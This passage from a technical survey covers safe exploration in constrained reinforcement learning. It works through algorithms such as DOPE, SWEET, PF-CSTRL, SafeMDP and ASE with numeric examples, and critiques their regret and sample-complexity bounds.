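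It may seem dangerous to let the program choose a favourable transition model. Suppose an action leads to the bad square with probability 0.03, but the data also allow zero, and the program plans with zero. The plan then underestimates the danger by 0.03 each time it uses this action. Whatever follows a wrong prediction can change the total cost by at most H. The policy's true expected cost therefore exceeds its expected cost under the chosen model by at most H times the errors in the transition probabilities, added up over the pairs that the policy visits. The penalty H·w covers this difference:

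true expected cost ≤ expected cost under the chosen model + expected sum of H·w ≤ pessimistic expected cost ≤ C̄.

The penalty factor in the paper is slightly too small. The true model and the chosen one can lie at opposite ends of an interval, two half-widths apart, so the penalty has to be 2H·w. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this larger value when describing DOPE. The correction changes only constants.

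With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy that DOPE runs is safe in this sense. As with Online-CRL, the guarantee covers the expected cost, not the cost of each run.

### How long the baseline has to run

At first the penalties are so large that even the baseline fails the pessimistic test. It passes once the estimation errors along its path add up to no more than the margin m. Bura and colleagues show that over K′ episodes of running the baseline, these errors total at most about |S|·√(|A|H⁴K′). If the baseline had failed the test in all of these episodes, the total would exceed K′·m. Both can be true only while K′ is below

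K_o = Õ( |S|²|A|H⁴ / (C̄ − C̄_b)² ).

In the three-state problem, this is 9 × 2 × 1,296 / 2.4² = 4,050 episodes, before constants and logarithms. In each of them the agent earns at least 7.2 less than the best policy would, so the baseline phase alone costs about 29,000 units of reward. (An appendix of the paper puts the baseline's expected cost at 0.3 instead of 0.6, which would shorten the phase to 3,200 episodes.)

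Yu and colleagues found a gap in this argument, which assumes that the penalties never grow. They can grow, because the half-widths depend on the estimated probabilities as well as on the counts. If an action has always led to the same place, its intervals are very narrow. The first time it leads somewhere else, the intervals widen, and the baseline could then fail a test it has already passed. Yu and colleagues suggest a slightly larger penalty that depends only on the counts and therefore can't grow.

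When the baseline phase is over, the best policy may still fail the test, but a mixture of the two can pass. Suppose the errors add 0.4 to the baseline's estimated cost of 0.6 and 2 to the best policy's cost of 3. The estimates are then 1 and 5, so an agent that follows each policy in half of its episodes just meets the limit of 3. If the baseline's true cost were 2.4, its estimate would be 2.8, and the best policy's share could be only about 9 per cent. As the errors shrink, this share approaches 100 per cent. DOPE doesn't compute this mixture itself, but the proof uses it to show that the program always has a reasonably good option. The regret bound is

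Õ( |S|H³/(C̄ − C̄_b) · √(|A|K) ),

which is lower than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √|S|. Both the baseline phase and the regret bound become worse as the margin shrinks. For the three-state problem, with rewards scaled to at most 1 and without constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Expected cost of the baseline | Margin | Episodes on the baseline | Regret bound for a million episodes |
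|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2,592 | 305,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 4,050 | 382,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 10,368 | 611,000 |
| 2.7 | 0.3 | 259,200 | 3.1 million |
| 2.97 | 0.03 | 25.9 million | 30.5 million |

No policy can lose more than 6 million in a million episodes, so the last bound is uninformative. If the limit is zero, as on the board with the bad square, no margin is possible, so neither OptPess-LP nor DOPE applies.

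### What happened in the simulations

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with three other algorithms in two environments and averaged the results over 20 runs. One environment was the three-state problem. In the other, a wireless base station sends video to a device and must keep the device's buffer from running empty, but may use its fast service for only five of ten steps on average. They measured violations by the strong sum. DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations in either environment, while OptCMDP had many.

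Exploring safely reduced the reward. In the video problem, DOPE's regret first grew in proportion to the number of episodes, K, while it ran the baseline, and then slowed to the expected √K rate. OptCMDP's regret slowed sooner because it did not have to explore safely. OptPess-LP kept choosing the baseline for so long that its regret was still growing linearly. The results were similar in a third environment, a shop that orders stock for a week.

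The published constants explain much of the difference. For a run of a million episodes on the three-state problem with δ = 0.1, OptPess-LP's penalties over six steps add up to at least 114·√(23.6/k) after k episodes. This total must fall below about 1.2 before the algorithm can leave the baseline, which takes more than 200,000 episodes. The corresponding minimum for DOPE is about 7,000 episodes, mainly because its intervals are very narrow for moves that always have the same result.

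Bura and colleagues also tried several baselines. Those with a higher expected cost, and so a smaller margin, led to slightly lower regret, the opposite of what the formulas suggest. A less cautious baseline earns more reward while it runs, but in the three-state problem this would not make up for the extra episodes if the baseline phase were as long as the formula requires. The simulations therefore do not confirm the bounds' dependence on the margin.

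Yu and colleagues reduce the pessimism further with an algorithm called DOPE+. DOPE's penalty allows for a wrong prediction to change the remaining cost by the full H at every step. This cannot happen within one episode, because the whole episode has a total cost of at most H. Yu and colleagues show that the variances of the predicted future cost sum to at most 2H² over an episode, whereas bounding each step separately gives H³. This lets them replace the factor 2H in the main part of the penalty with 8√H. The regret bound shrinks by a factor of √H, and the baseline phase shrinks by a factor of H, to 675 episodes in the three-state problem. If the margin is a fixed share of H, the regret bound is within a factor of √|S| of the known minimum for problems without constraints.

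The new factor is smaller than the old one only if H is above 16. Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a modified three-state problem with H = 30, running 200,000 episodes and averaging the results over five runs. Both algorithms had zero violation, and DOPE+ had lower regret. The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because the simulation must have used smaller constants than the published ones. The published penalty contains a further term that would exceed 100,000 per step throughout these episodes, while the limit can be at most 30.

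### Where would the baseline come from?

A critic could object that requiring a baseline with a known cost assumes the solution, since the learner is supposed to find out how to behave safely but must first be given a policy that already does. The experiments support this objection. Bura and colleagues computed their baselines by solving each problem with a stricter limit, and this requires the true transition model, which the algorithm then has to learn.

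In these problems, though, a baseline is easy to find without the model. Staying in place and using the fast service are the only actions with a cost, so an agent that never takes them has an expected cost of zero. The same holds whenever the cost comes from the agent's own choices, such as transmission power or spending. A baseline is harder to find when the cost depends on where the agent ends up. On the board, standing still is safe only if the robot cannot slip, and a helicopter in the air cannot stay safe by doing nothing.

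The usual reply is that such systems are already in operation. A power grid has a controller, and a delivery company has drivers. Their records can show that a policy is safe if the limit on its accident rate is not too strict. If a policy completes 300 independent runs without an accident, we can be 95 per cent confident that its accident rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million accident-free runs. Few systems have records that long, and a completely new machine has no record at all.

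The learner doesn't need to know the baseline's exact cost. Liu and colleagues note that OptPess-LP can do without it, and in principle a learner could estimate it by running the baseline. In the three-state problem, about 150 episodes are enough to estimate the cost to within 0.6 with 90 per cent confidence, far fewer than the 4,050 episodes of the baseline phase. But it is hard to be sure, before the first run, that the cost is below the limit.

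Partial knowledge of the environment can also be enough. Bura and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, AlwaysSafe, for problems where the features that matter for safety can be separated from the rest. It derives a safe baseline from a model of those features alone. It had no violations in the three-state problem, but it has no regret guarantee, and its regret did not slow to √K growth during the test. Knowledge can also come from a mentor the agent can ask for help, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues.

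The 2026 algorithms FlexDOME and SVAE need no baseline but allow some violations. The two-door example shows that neither could have avoided violations altogether, because the information they start with is not enough to identify a safe first action.

### From low regret to a single good policy

DOPE's guarantee bounds regret, and therefore the average loss over all episodes, but doesn't identify which policy to keep at the end. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, need a single good policy because they study several agents, such as cars at a junction, that take turns improving their behaviour under a shared safety limit. Each agent solves a CMDP while the others keep their policies fixed.

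Their conversion is simple. An agent runs DOPE for T episodes, then runs each of the T policies again for M episodes to estimate its reward, and keeps the best one. At least one policy is as good as the average, and the tests are safe because all the policies are. DOPE's regret bound implies that T has to be of order |S|²|A|H⁶/(m²ε²) to bring the average loss down to ε, and M has to be of order H²/ε² to measure a reward that accurately. With H samples per episode, the total for one agent is about

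|S|²|A|H⁹ / (ε⁴m²) samples.

In the three-state problem with ε = 0.2 and rewards scaled to at most 1, T is about 3.6 million and M is 900, so the tests take 3.3 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But an agent could test only ten policies, chosen at random, which takes 9,000 episodes. No safe policy can beat the best safe policy, so no loss is negative, and at least half of the policies lose no more than twice the average. The chance that all ten lose more than that is below one in 1,000.

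Even 3.6 million episodes is far more than the roughly 130,000 in the bound for the online algorithm that returns a strictly feasible policy but may violate the limit while it learns. Part of the gap may come from looser analysis, since nobody has proved that safe practice requires this many episodes.

Alatur and colleagues also need a baseline for every turn. The policies from the previous turn satisfy the constraint, but good policies tend to use up the whole limit, leaving the next agent no margin to explore. Alatur and colleagues therefore assume that each agent can obtain a policy with a margin of at least some fixed size, whatever safe policies the others follow.

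## Can safe exploration cover enough to plan for any later task?

One advantage of sampling every state-action pair in advance, rather than learning by acting, is that the samples do not depend on the task. If the goal square moves or the cost limit changes, a planner can solve the new problem with the old data. DOPE chooses its policies for one reward, and the data they produce may be of little use for another.

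Reward-free exploration gives a learner that has to act the same flexibility, but the method of Jin and colleagues trains the robot to reach every significant state, including the bad ones. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the robot can explore without restrictions, using any reward-free method, and apply whatever constraints the user names only when planning. This takes at most on the order of H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² episodes. The final policy takes the constraints into account, but nothing limits the harm the robot does while it collects the data.

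### SWEET step by step

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, apply a constraint during exploration as well. Their method, SWEET, starts with a safe baseline policy and a known baseline margin m. The robot knows the cost of every state-action pair but not the transition model. Each policy it explores with must keep the expected cost within the limit. Afterwards, the user may name any reward and any new constraint. Without further data, the planner must return a policy that meets the new constraint and earns within ε of the best reward possible under it. Rewards and costs are scaled so that each totals at most 1 per episode.

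SWEET works as follows:

1. Take the current exploration policy, which at first is the baseline, and replace a small share of its actions with random ones. Run it and record what happens.
2. Estimate the transition model from the data so far.
3. For each policy π, compute an upper bound U(π) on the model error. Under π, the estimated model's prediction of any expected total reward or cost is off by at most U(π).
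4. Add U to the estimated cost of the baseline. If the sum is not far enough below the limit, keep exploring with the baseline. Otherwise, certify every policy whose estimated cost plus U is within the limit.
5. Pick the certified policy with the largest U and return to step 1. Once the largest U is below a threshold, stop exploring.
6. When the user names a task, find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated new cost plus U is within the new limit.

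Random actions could push a certified policy's expected cost over the limit. If the robot acts at random with probability ε₀ at each of t steps, the expected cost changes by at most ε₀·t, so SWEET lowers the limit by this amount in step 4. Random actions help when there are too many states to list. Tabular-SWEET, the version for small problems such as the three-by-three board, doesn't use them. Policies that use untried actions have a large U, so step 5 leads the robot to those actions anyway.

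To compute U, Tabular-SWEET gives each state-action pair an artificial reward proportional to H/n, where n is the number of visits to that pair at that step. It calculates how much of this reward the policy would collect in the estimated model, caps the amount at 1, takes the square root, and multiplies by four. Quadrupling the visits to every pair therefore roughly halves U.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the baseline has an expected cost of 0, which makes the margin 0.1. Tabular-SWEET requires the baseline to pass the test in step 4 with half of this margin to spare, so its estimated cost plus U must be below 0.05. If the baseline's U is still 0.3, the robot keeps running the baseline. Once that U has fallen to 0.04, other policies become available. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.02 and a U of 0.07 gets a certificate because the sum is below the limit, but one with an estimated cost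 of 0 and a U of 0.2 does not.

### Learning about unsafe policies from safe mixtures

When exploration stops, U is small for every certified policy. But a later task may require a policy that would have broken the exploration limit, for example if the user drops the constraint or replaces it with one on a different cost.

SWEET can handle this because its limit applies to an average. Suppose a risky policy always enters the bad square, which costs 1 and ends the episode. The robot cannot run this policy every time, but it can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode and run the risky policy with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost is then exactly 0.1. In general, the largest share that the risky policy can have is

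γ = (limit − baseline cost) / (risky policy's cost − baseline cost).

For every such mixture, some ordinary policy without the coin visits each state-action pair as often as the mixture does at each step. SWEET's search therefore includes the mixtures.

The mixture's uncertainty also includes part of the risky policy's. Huang and colleagues construct U to be concave, so a mixture's U is at least the weighted average of U for its parts. If the risky policy has a share γ, the mixture's U is at least γ times the risky policy's. Suppose exploration stops when no certified policy has a U above 0.001. The risky policy can have a share of at least 0.099 in a certified mixture, so its own U is at most about 0.01. The estimated model is therefore reasonably accurate for the risky policy too, although the robot was never allowed to follow it in every episode.

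Concavity depends on what is capped in calculating U. Earlier methods usually cap the value of each action separately, while Huang and colleagues cap the average over the policy's actions.

### What "nearly no additional" means

The title of the paper promises nearly the same sample complexity as exploration without constraints. For Tabular-SWEET, the number of episodes is, up to constants and logarithms,

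H|S|²|A| / ζ² · ( 1/(ε²ζ′²) + 1/m² ),

where ζ is the Slater constant during exploration and ζ′ is the smallest Slater constant of any later constraint. If the later task has no constraint, ζ′ drops out. Without any constraints, the best known figure is H|S|²|A|/ε².

The dependence on ε, the horizon and the numbers of states and actions is the same in both, and this is what the title refers to. The factors containing ζ and ζ′ count as constants, but they can be large. On the board with H = 10 and a limit of 0.1, suppose ζ, ζ′ and m are all 0.1. An error of 0.2 on the earlier scale, where the total reward could reach 10, corresponds to ε = 0.02 here. The formulas then give:

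| Constraint | Episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 million |
| During exploration only | 842 million |
| During exploration, and a new one afterwards | 81 billion |

Safe exploration alone multiplies the number by about 100, and a new constraint multiplies it by nearly 100 again. These figures assume that entering the bad square ends the episode. If the robot could stay there for all ten steps, the total cost could reach 10. Dividing all costs by 10 to fit SWEET's scale would shrink ζ to 0.01 and raise the factor for safe exploration to at least 10,000.

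The second factor of 100 comes from requiring strict feasibility and has little to do with how the robot explores. Vaswani and colleagues proved that strict feasibility requires many more samples even with a generative model.

The first factor reflects the extra episodes that safe exploration needs, and part of it seems to come from a loose inequality in the proof. U is four times the square root of a concave quantity, so a mixture that gives the risky policy a share of 0.1 has at least √0.1, or 0.32, of the risky policy's U. The proof uses only 0.1. With the stronger inequality, the same steps appear to give 1/ζ instead of 1/ζ², so safe exploration would take about ten times as many episodes as unrestricted exploration.

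For larger problems, Huang and colleagues analyse *low-rank* MDPs, in which the transition probabilities depend on d hidden features of each state-action pair. Here the robot does need random actions, so at two steps of each episode it acts at random with probability m/6, or one time in 60 with a margin of 0.1. The bound is H³d⁴|A|²/ε² episodes without constraints, and safe exploration multiplies it by 1/(m²ζ²), which is 10,000 in the example. "Nearly no additional" is therefore a fair description of how the bounds grow with the size of the problem, but it is misleading about how long a robot with a strict limit has to explore.

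### A thousand samples from the bad square

The sample count is also a poor measure of harm. With a limit of 0.1, collecting 1,000 samples from the bad square takes at least 10,000 episodes on average. A robot without a limit could do it in 1,000 episodes, but both robots enter the square 1,000 times. The limit spreads the harm over more episodes without reducing the total.

SWEET's selection rule even favors using up the allowance, because it picks the certified policy with the largest model error, and the robot usually knows least about the places it has had to avoid. Over 842 million episodes, the limit permits 84 million entries into the bad square. An unrestricted robot that stops after 8.1 million episodes can enter it at most 8.1 million times. Both figures are maximums, and the actual counts may be far lower. But even if the better proof reduced the 842 million episodes to 81 million,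 the limit would still permit 8.1 million entries.

Huang and colleagues call their constraint stricter than the usual limit on expected cost because it applies in every episode. But within each episode it still limits only an average, which is taken over the outcomes of the coin toss as well.

A hard constraint rules out mixing because it allows no samples from the bad square. SWEET would never finish under such a constraint, because its stopping threshold is proportional to ζ, which is zero when the limit is zero.

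Xiong and colleagues have a reward-free algorithm for limits on single steps, SRF-UCRL, which needs no baseline but tolerates some violations. It returns a nearly optimal and nearly safe policy for any later reward after

Õ( (|S|²|A|H²/ε + H⁴|S||A|/ε²) · (|S| + log(1/δ)) )

episodes, with a total violation of order √(|S|T) over T steps. With ε = 0.2 on the earlier scale, this is about 82 million episodes on the board and a total violation of about 86,000, without constants and logarithms.

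This is far less than the 84 million entries that SWEET's limit permits, but SRF-UCRL's guarantee is also weaker. It requires the unsafe states to be the same during and after exploration, so the robot only has to learn where they are and how to avoid them. SWEET's guarantee must also cover the case where a user later allows the robot to enter the bad square.

### Spreading visits evenly

SWEET has to search through all certified policies for the one with the largest error, which is hard when a neural network represents the policy. A common alternative is to look for a single policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible. The usual measure of evenness is the entropy of the visit frequencies,

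−Σ λ(s,a) · log λ(s,a),

where λ(s,a) is the share of its time that the robot spends on each state-action pair. (Later steps of an episode usually count a little less.) Equal time on all 36 pairs of the board gives an entropy of 3.58, while equal time on only four of them gives 1.39.

According to Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, practical methods for doing this under constraints have been largely heuristic. Their own algorithm maximises the entropy minus a penalty, β times the square of the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. It repeatedly runs a batch of episodes, estimates the visit frequencies, and turns them into an artificial reward for each pair:

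−log λ(s,a) − 1 − 2β · (excess over the limit) · c(s,a).

The reward is larger for rarely visited pairs. Its first term is 6.9 at a frequency of 0.001, compared with 2.3 at a frequency of 0.1. While the policy exceeds the limit, the reward is reduced for pairs with high cost. The algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly to collect more of this reward.

The penalty is so small near the limit that the best policy usually slightly exceeds it. If one more unit of cost would raise the entropy by 1, the gain and the penalty balance at an excess of 1/(2β), which is 0.005 for β = 100. Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best possible entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε on average. They assume that some policy satisfies the constraint, but its cost may equal the limit.

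The theorem does not bound the cost of the policies that the robot runs before the final one, or guarantee that the resulting data are sufficient to plan for every later reward. SWEET would give a certificate for each policy, but this method gives a good spread of visits, whose usefulness depends on the task.

### Safe exploration for several goals

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider users who know what they care about but not how much. A delivery company may want its robots to be fast and to save battery power, and decide later how to balance the two. The algorithm PF-CSTRL explores once, without knowing the balance, and can then plan for any set of weights. For each goal, the planner compares the policy's score with the best score that any safe policy achieves. It multiplies this shortfall by the goal's weight and chooses a policy that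 keeps the largest weighted shortfall small. (It uses a smooth approximation of the maximum.)

This guarantee is narrower than SWEET's, because the list of goals and the safety constraints stay the same. But PF-CSTRL learns the costs of individual actions from noisy observations, as it does the rewards, instead of requiring them in advance.

PF-CSTRL tosses the coin from the mixing argument explicitly. Before each episode it computes an exploratory policy and the highest expected cost that this policy could plausibly have. It then runs the baseline with probability

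(highest plausible cost − limit) / (highest plausible cost − baseline cost),

or zero if the highest plausible cost is within the limit. For a highest plausible cost of 1, a limit of 0.1 and a baseline cost of 0, this probability is 0.9.

The coin lets the robot explore from the first episode. If the robot knows only that the total cost of ten steps is at most 10, it runs the baseline with probability 0.99 and otherwise chooses all its actions at random. Li and colleagues count this as zero violation, and the expected cost before the coin toss is indeed at most 0.1. But if the robot has to explore after the toss, it may be following a policy it knows nothing about. Their "stepwise" constraints have the same weakness, because they limit the expected cost at a given step.

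PF-CSTRL is also more sensitive to a small margin than SWEET. Under the two bounds, halving the baseline margin multiplies the number of exploration episodes by about 16 for PF-CSTRL. For SWEET, it multiplies the number by about four if the Slater constant also halves and the later task has no constraint.

### Finding the baseline first

Li and colleagues also show what a learner can do without a known baseline. If the baseline is known but its cost is not, the robot runs it until the data show that the cost is below the limit, and no violation occurs. If the baseline itself is unknown, they assume only that some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit. The learner does not need to know this policy or the size of the gap. It finds a baseline in an estimation phase:

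1. One learning algorithm chooses policies that reduce a weighted sum of the costs. A second one raises the weights of the constraints that the robot is closest to breaking, or is already breaking.
2. After each episode, the robot adds the difference between the limit and the observed cost to a running total for each constraint.
3. The phase ends when the smallest total exceeds a threshold that grows roughly like √t, where t is the number of episodes so far. If the policies stay below the limits by a fixed amount on average, the totals grow in proportion to t and eventually pass the threshold.
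4. The new baseline is a random choice among all the policies the robot has run in this phase, together with a cautious estimate of their average cost.

With high probability, the phase takes at most

Õ( (H⁴|S|²|A| + N·d²) / ρ² )

episodes, where N is the number of constraints and d is the highest possible cost of an episode. The gap ρ plays the role of the Slater constant when there are several constraints. It is the largest room to spare that a single policy can have under all of them at once. After this phase PF-CSTRL explores with the new baseline, and every further policy meets the limits in expectation.

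The total violation is at most d times the length of the estimation phase, however long the robot explores afterwards, so Li and colleagues call it constant. On the board with a limit of 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and d = 10, the formula gives 324 million episodes and a violation of up to 3.24 billion, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The second number assumes that the robot spends every step of the phase on the bad square. The real violation should be much smaller because the first algorithm learns to reduce the cost throughout the phase, but the paper has no experiments that measure it.

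Instead of starting from a known baseline, the learner goes through an estimation phase in which it may do harm, which the two-door example shows is unavoidable. Some harm may continue after this phase, because the new baseline is a mixture of policies that can include early, dangerous ones.

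## What can be learned about states that must never be visited?

SWEET learns about a dangerous policy by running it in a small share of its episodes. If a single visit to the bad square would destroy the robot, the robot can never run such a policy and has to learn about the square in other ways. It can measure the ground nearby, practise in a similar but harmless place, or ask someone who knows about the square.

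It also needs a place to start, because without prior knowledge even the first step could do harm, as in the two-door example. Methods that learn from nearby or similar places therefore begin with an *initial safe set*, the states or state-action pairs that the robot already knows are harmless. One square is enough if the robot can stand still on it. For a quadrotor, the set might contain various hovering positions.

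### How far one measurement reaches

Suppose a robot crosses soft ground and sinks wherever firmness is below 2. It can measure firmness only where it stands, but it knows that firmness changes by at most 0.5 per metre. This maximum rate of change is called a *Lipschitz constant*, L.

The robot takes a measurement and, after allowing for noise, concludes that the firmness under it is at least 4.5. At a distance of d metres, the firmness is then at least 4.5 − 0.5d, so all the ground within (4.5 − 2)/0.5 = 5 metres is firm enough. In general,

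certified radius = (lower bound on the measured value − threshold) / L.

The robot can drive to the edge of this circle and measure again. If the firmness there is at least 3, the new circle has a radius of 2 metres. If the firmness is known only to be at least 2.1, the radius is 20 centimetres. The robot takes shorter steps as the ground gets softer, and finds roughly where the danger begins without entering it.

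Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, build an algorithm called SafeMDP on this rule. It assumes that the robot knows exactly where each move leads and has to learn only which places are safe. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a quantity from measurements at similar points, supplies a lower and an upper bound for every state. SafeMDP then repeats four steps:

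1. Mark every state that the radius rule certifies from the current safe set.
2. Add those marked states that the robot can reach in one move from the current set, provided it can also get back through marked states.
3. Within the enlarged set, list the states where a favourable measurement could certify new ground.
4. Drive along the shortest safe path to the listed state with the widest gap between its bounds, measure there and update the model.

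In the example, suppose the upper bound on the first square's firmness is 5.5. A favourable measurement could then extend the radius from 5 to 7 metres, so the robot has a reason to measure that square again if any others lie between 5 and 7 metres from it.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars divided into one-metre squares. The rover had to infer the heights of unvisited squares from measurements it took along the way, whereas the one in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiment could measure terrain from a distance. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave some room for error.

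Within 525 measurements, a rover using SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater it could not have left. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version checked only for a way back, and since the transition model treated every square as reachable, it drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Without the third step, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

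### When the ground is rougher than assumed

If firmness can change by 1 per metre, the measurement of 4.5 guarantees safety only within 2.5 metres. A robot that relies on the smaller constant will treat four times as much ground as safe, and at a distance of 5 metres the firmness could be as low as −0.5.

The Gaussian process needs a further assumption, which is harder to check. Its bounds lie √β standard deviations above and below the predicted value, with

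β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of measurements, γ is the most information that t measurements could provide, and B limits how rough the safety function is. B is a limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of roughness that depends on how strongly the model relates nearby points. Even with γ = 1, δ = 0.1 and t = 100, and leaving out B, √β is about 314. The resulting intervals would be too wide to be of much use, so Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiment. Under their formula, the bounds are then only 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction. A normally distributed value falls below such a lower bound about 8 per cent of the time. The rover was safe in the simulation, but the theorem does not cover this setting.

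*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) criticises this practice in a related family of algorithms, which tune a machine's settings while it runs. It finds that almost all implementations replace the proven intervals with a fixed width, and its simulations show that the true function can then leave the interval even in fairly easy cases. Sharper formulas give valid intervals that are only slightly wider, but they still require B, and unsafe trials follow if B is too small. The longer paper behind this work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), finds no practically relevant example in which anyone has derived B from realistic prior knowledge.

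Their remedy, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose promising measurements. It uses the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise to decide what is safe. If the robot measures a firmness of 5 and the error is at most 0.5, the lower bound is 4.5 and the certified radius is again 5 metres. The guarantee still fails if the constant is too small. But an engineer can judge whether firmness could change by more than 0.5 per metre, and may be able to derive a limit on that rate from physics or a detailed simulation.

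### When the robot does not know where its moves lead

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to the moves themselves. The robot counts as safe whenever it can return to the initial safe set, so it needs no firmness readings. An action always has the same result in a given state. The robot does not know these results in advance, only that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

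In one test, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is dry between −3 and 3, which is the initial safe set. Further out, mud shortens the jumps, and from 9 onwards the robot cannot move. The Lipschitz constant is 3, so if the robot makes the same jump from two places one unit apart, the landing points are at most three units apart.

Suppose the robot knows that a jump of three units to the left from position 3 lands at 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within three units of 0, between −3 and 3. All these landing points are safe, so position 4 is safe too, although the robot has never been there. The jump would actually land at 1.5. The robot can repeat the argument with the enlarged safe set and the mirror image of this jump to certify 4.33, then 4.44, and so on towards 4.5, but it needs new data to get further.

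If the robot wrongly assumed a constant of 1, it would use the same argument to certify position 6, then 9, then 12 as safe, including mud it could never escape. A constant that is too large only slows the robot down. When the constant is valid, safety is certain rather than just highly probable, because the argument involves no statistics.

The robot chooses the action that should remove the most uncertainty per move. In a second test, on a hill, Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with choosing the action that should enlarge the safe set the most. Under the enlargement rule, the robot extended the safe set to −6.2 on one side, got stuck there, and never certified more than 1.7 on the other side, where the true limit was 6.6. The uncertainty rule did better, but even it had not found the whole safe set after 600 actions. Both tests took place on a line, and the number of boundary states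 to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

SafeMDP and this method both require moves with fixed results. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP to random moves, but the robot must know their probabilities. If a move usually reaches its target but sometimes slips to the next square, the robot may try it only when both squares are certified. For the return journey, every state must have an action with some chance of bringing the robot closer to the proven set and no chance of taking it to an uncertified state. The robot then eventually gets back, though it may need several attempts.

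### The practice tightrope

A tightrope walker can learn little from the ground nearby, because every part of the rope is over the drop. Roderick and colleagues suggest practising on an identical rope a few feet above the ground. Their algorithm, ASE (Analogous Safe-state Exploration), applies what the agent learns in safe states to similar states that may be dangerous, when actions have random outcomes with unknown probabilities. The agent knows from the start which state-action pairs do immediate harm, such as hitting the ground from a great height, but not which earlier actions might lead to them.

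The user supplies two things. One is a mapping α that matches outcomes, for example "one step further along the high rope" with "one step further along the practice rope". The other is a distance Δ, which limits how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ:

Σ_s′ | P(s′|s,a) − P(α(s′)|s̃,ã) | ≤ Δ.

Here (s,a) is a pair on the high rope and (s̃,ã) is its counterpart on the practice rope. Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.90 on one rope and 0.89 on the other, and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The probabilities of succeeding and of staying in place each differ by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

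Practice on the low rope gives an estimate of the probabilities there and a limit on the estimate's total error. Adding Δ to this limit makes it valid for the high rope. To walk the high rope safely, the agent needs to know every outcome that could occur there, so ASE also requires prior knowledge of a number τ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ. If the error limit is less than τ/2, an outcome with an estimated probability of zero must be impossible, because assigning zero to a possible outcome would mean an error of at least τ.

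With 40 states, τ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.001 per estimate, the formula in the paper requires about 28,000 practice steps for each pair if the ropes are identical, and 77,000 if the distance is 0.02. Seeing every outcome of probability 0.1 or more at least once, with the same confidence, would take only about 88 steps. The formula requires more steps because it limits the errors in all the probabilities at once, whereas safety depends only on which outcomes are possible.

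ASE enlarges its safe set as follows:

1. List all harmless pairs outside the set whose possible outcomes it now knows.
2. Remove pairs that it cannot reach from the safe set.
3. Remove pairs from which there is no way back to the safe set.
4. Remove pairs with any possible outcome that lies outside both the safe set and the list.
5. Repeat the removals until nothing changes, then add the remaining pairs to the safe set.

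The first step onto the high rope can therefore be added to the set only along with a complete route back, so the walker must have practised turning round as well as walking forward.

### Practising only what the plan needs

An agent that tried everything in its initial safe set would waste time learning about actions it never uses. ASE avoids this by first planning the most rewarding route under the most favourable model that fits the data. If the whole route lies inside the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, ASE finds each step where the route would leave the set and checks what could happen next, looking one move ahead, then two, and so on. When it finds a state-action pair whose outcomes it doesn't know well enough, it sends the agent to try the most similar pairs inside the safe set. If no similar pair exists, it marks the exit as unsafe and plans another route.

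Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE is *Safe-PAC-MDP*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a harmful action. A polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and 1/τ also bounds the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below that of the best safe policy. Roderick and colleagues do not claim this bound is tight. One factor in it, the number of samples per pair, grows with at least the fourth power of the time the agent needs to travel between safe states.

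ASE was tested in two simulated games. In the first, the agent starts on an island of seven by seven squares, with four smaller islands around it and a line of deadly squares between them. It can jump over the line, but 60 per cent of its moves slip to the left or right of the target. ASE treats jumps in places up to five squares apart as analogous, so the agent can practise in the middle of its own island. In the second game, the agent jumps between platforms, and the height of a jump depends on whether it takes off from sand, ice or concrete. It can reach the next platform only from concrete.

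| Algorithm | Unsafe states entered, islands | Unsafe states entered, platforms |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE, which follows the optimistic route without safety checks | 85 | 83 |
| Random actions mixed with the best known ones | 915 | 768 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |

Versions of R-MAX and the random method that stayed inside ASE's safe set also avoided all unsafe states, but they made far more poor decisions before they learned a good policy. In the platform game, ASE mainly explored the concrete side of the first platform, while the safe version of R-MAX explored the whole platform.

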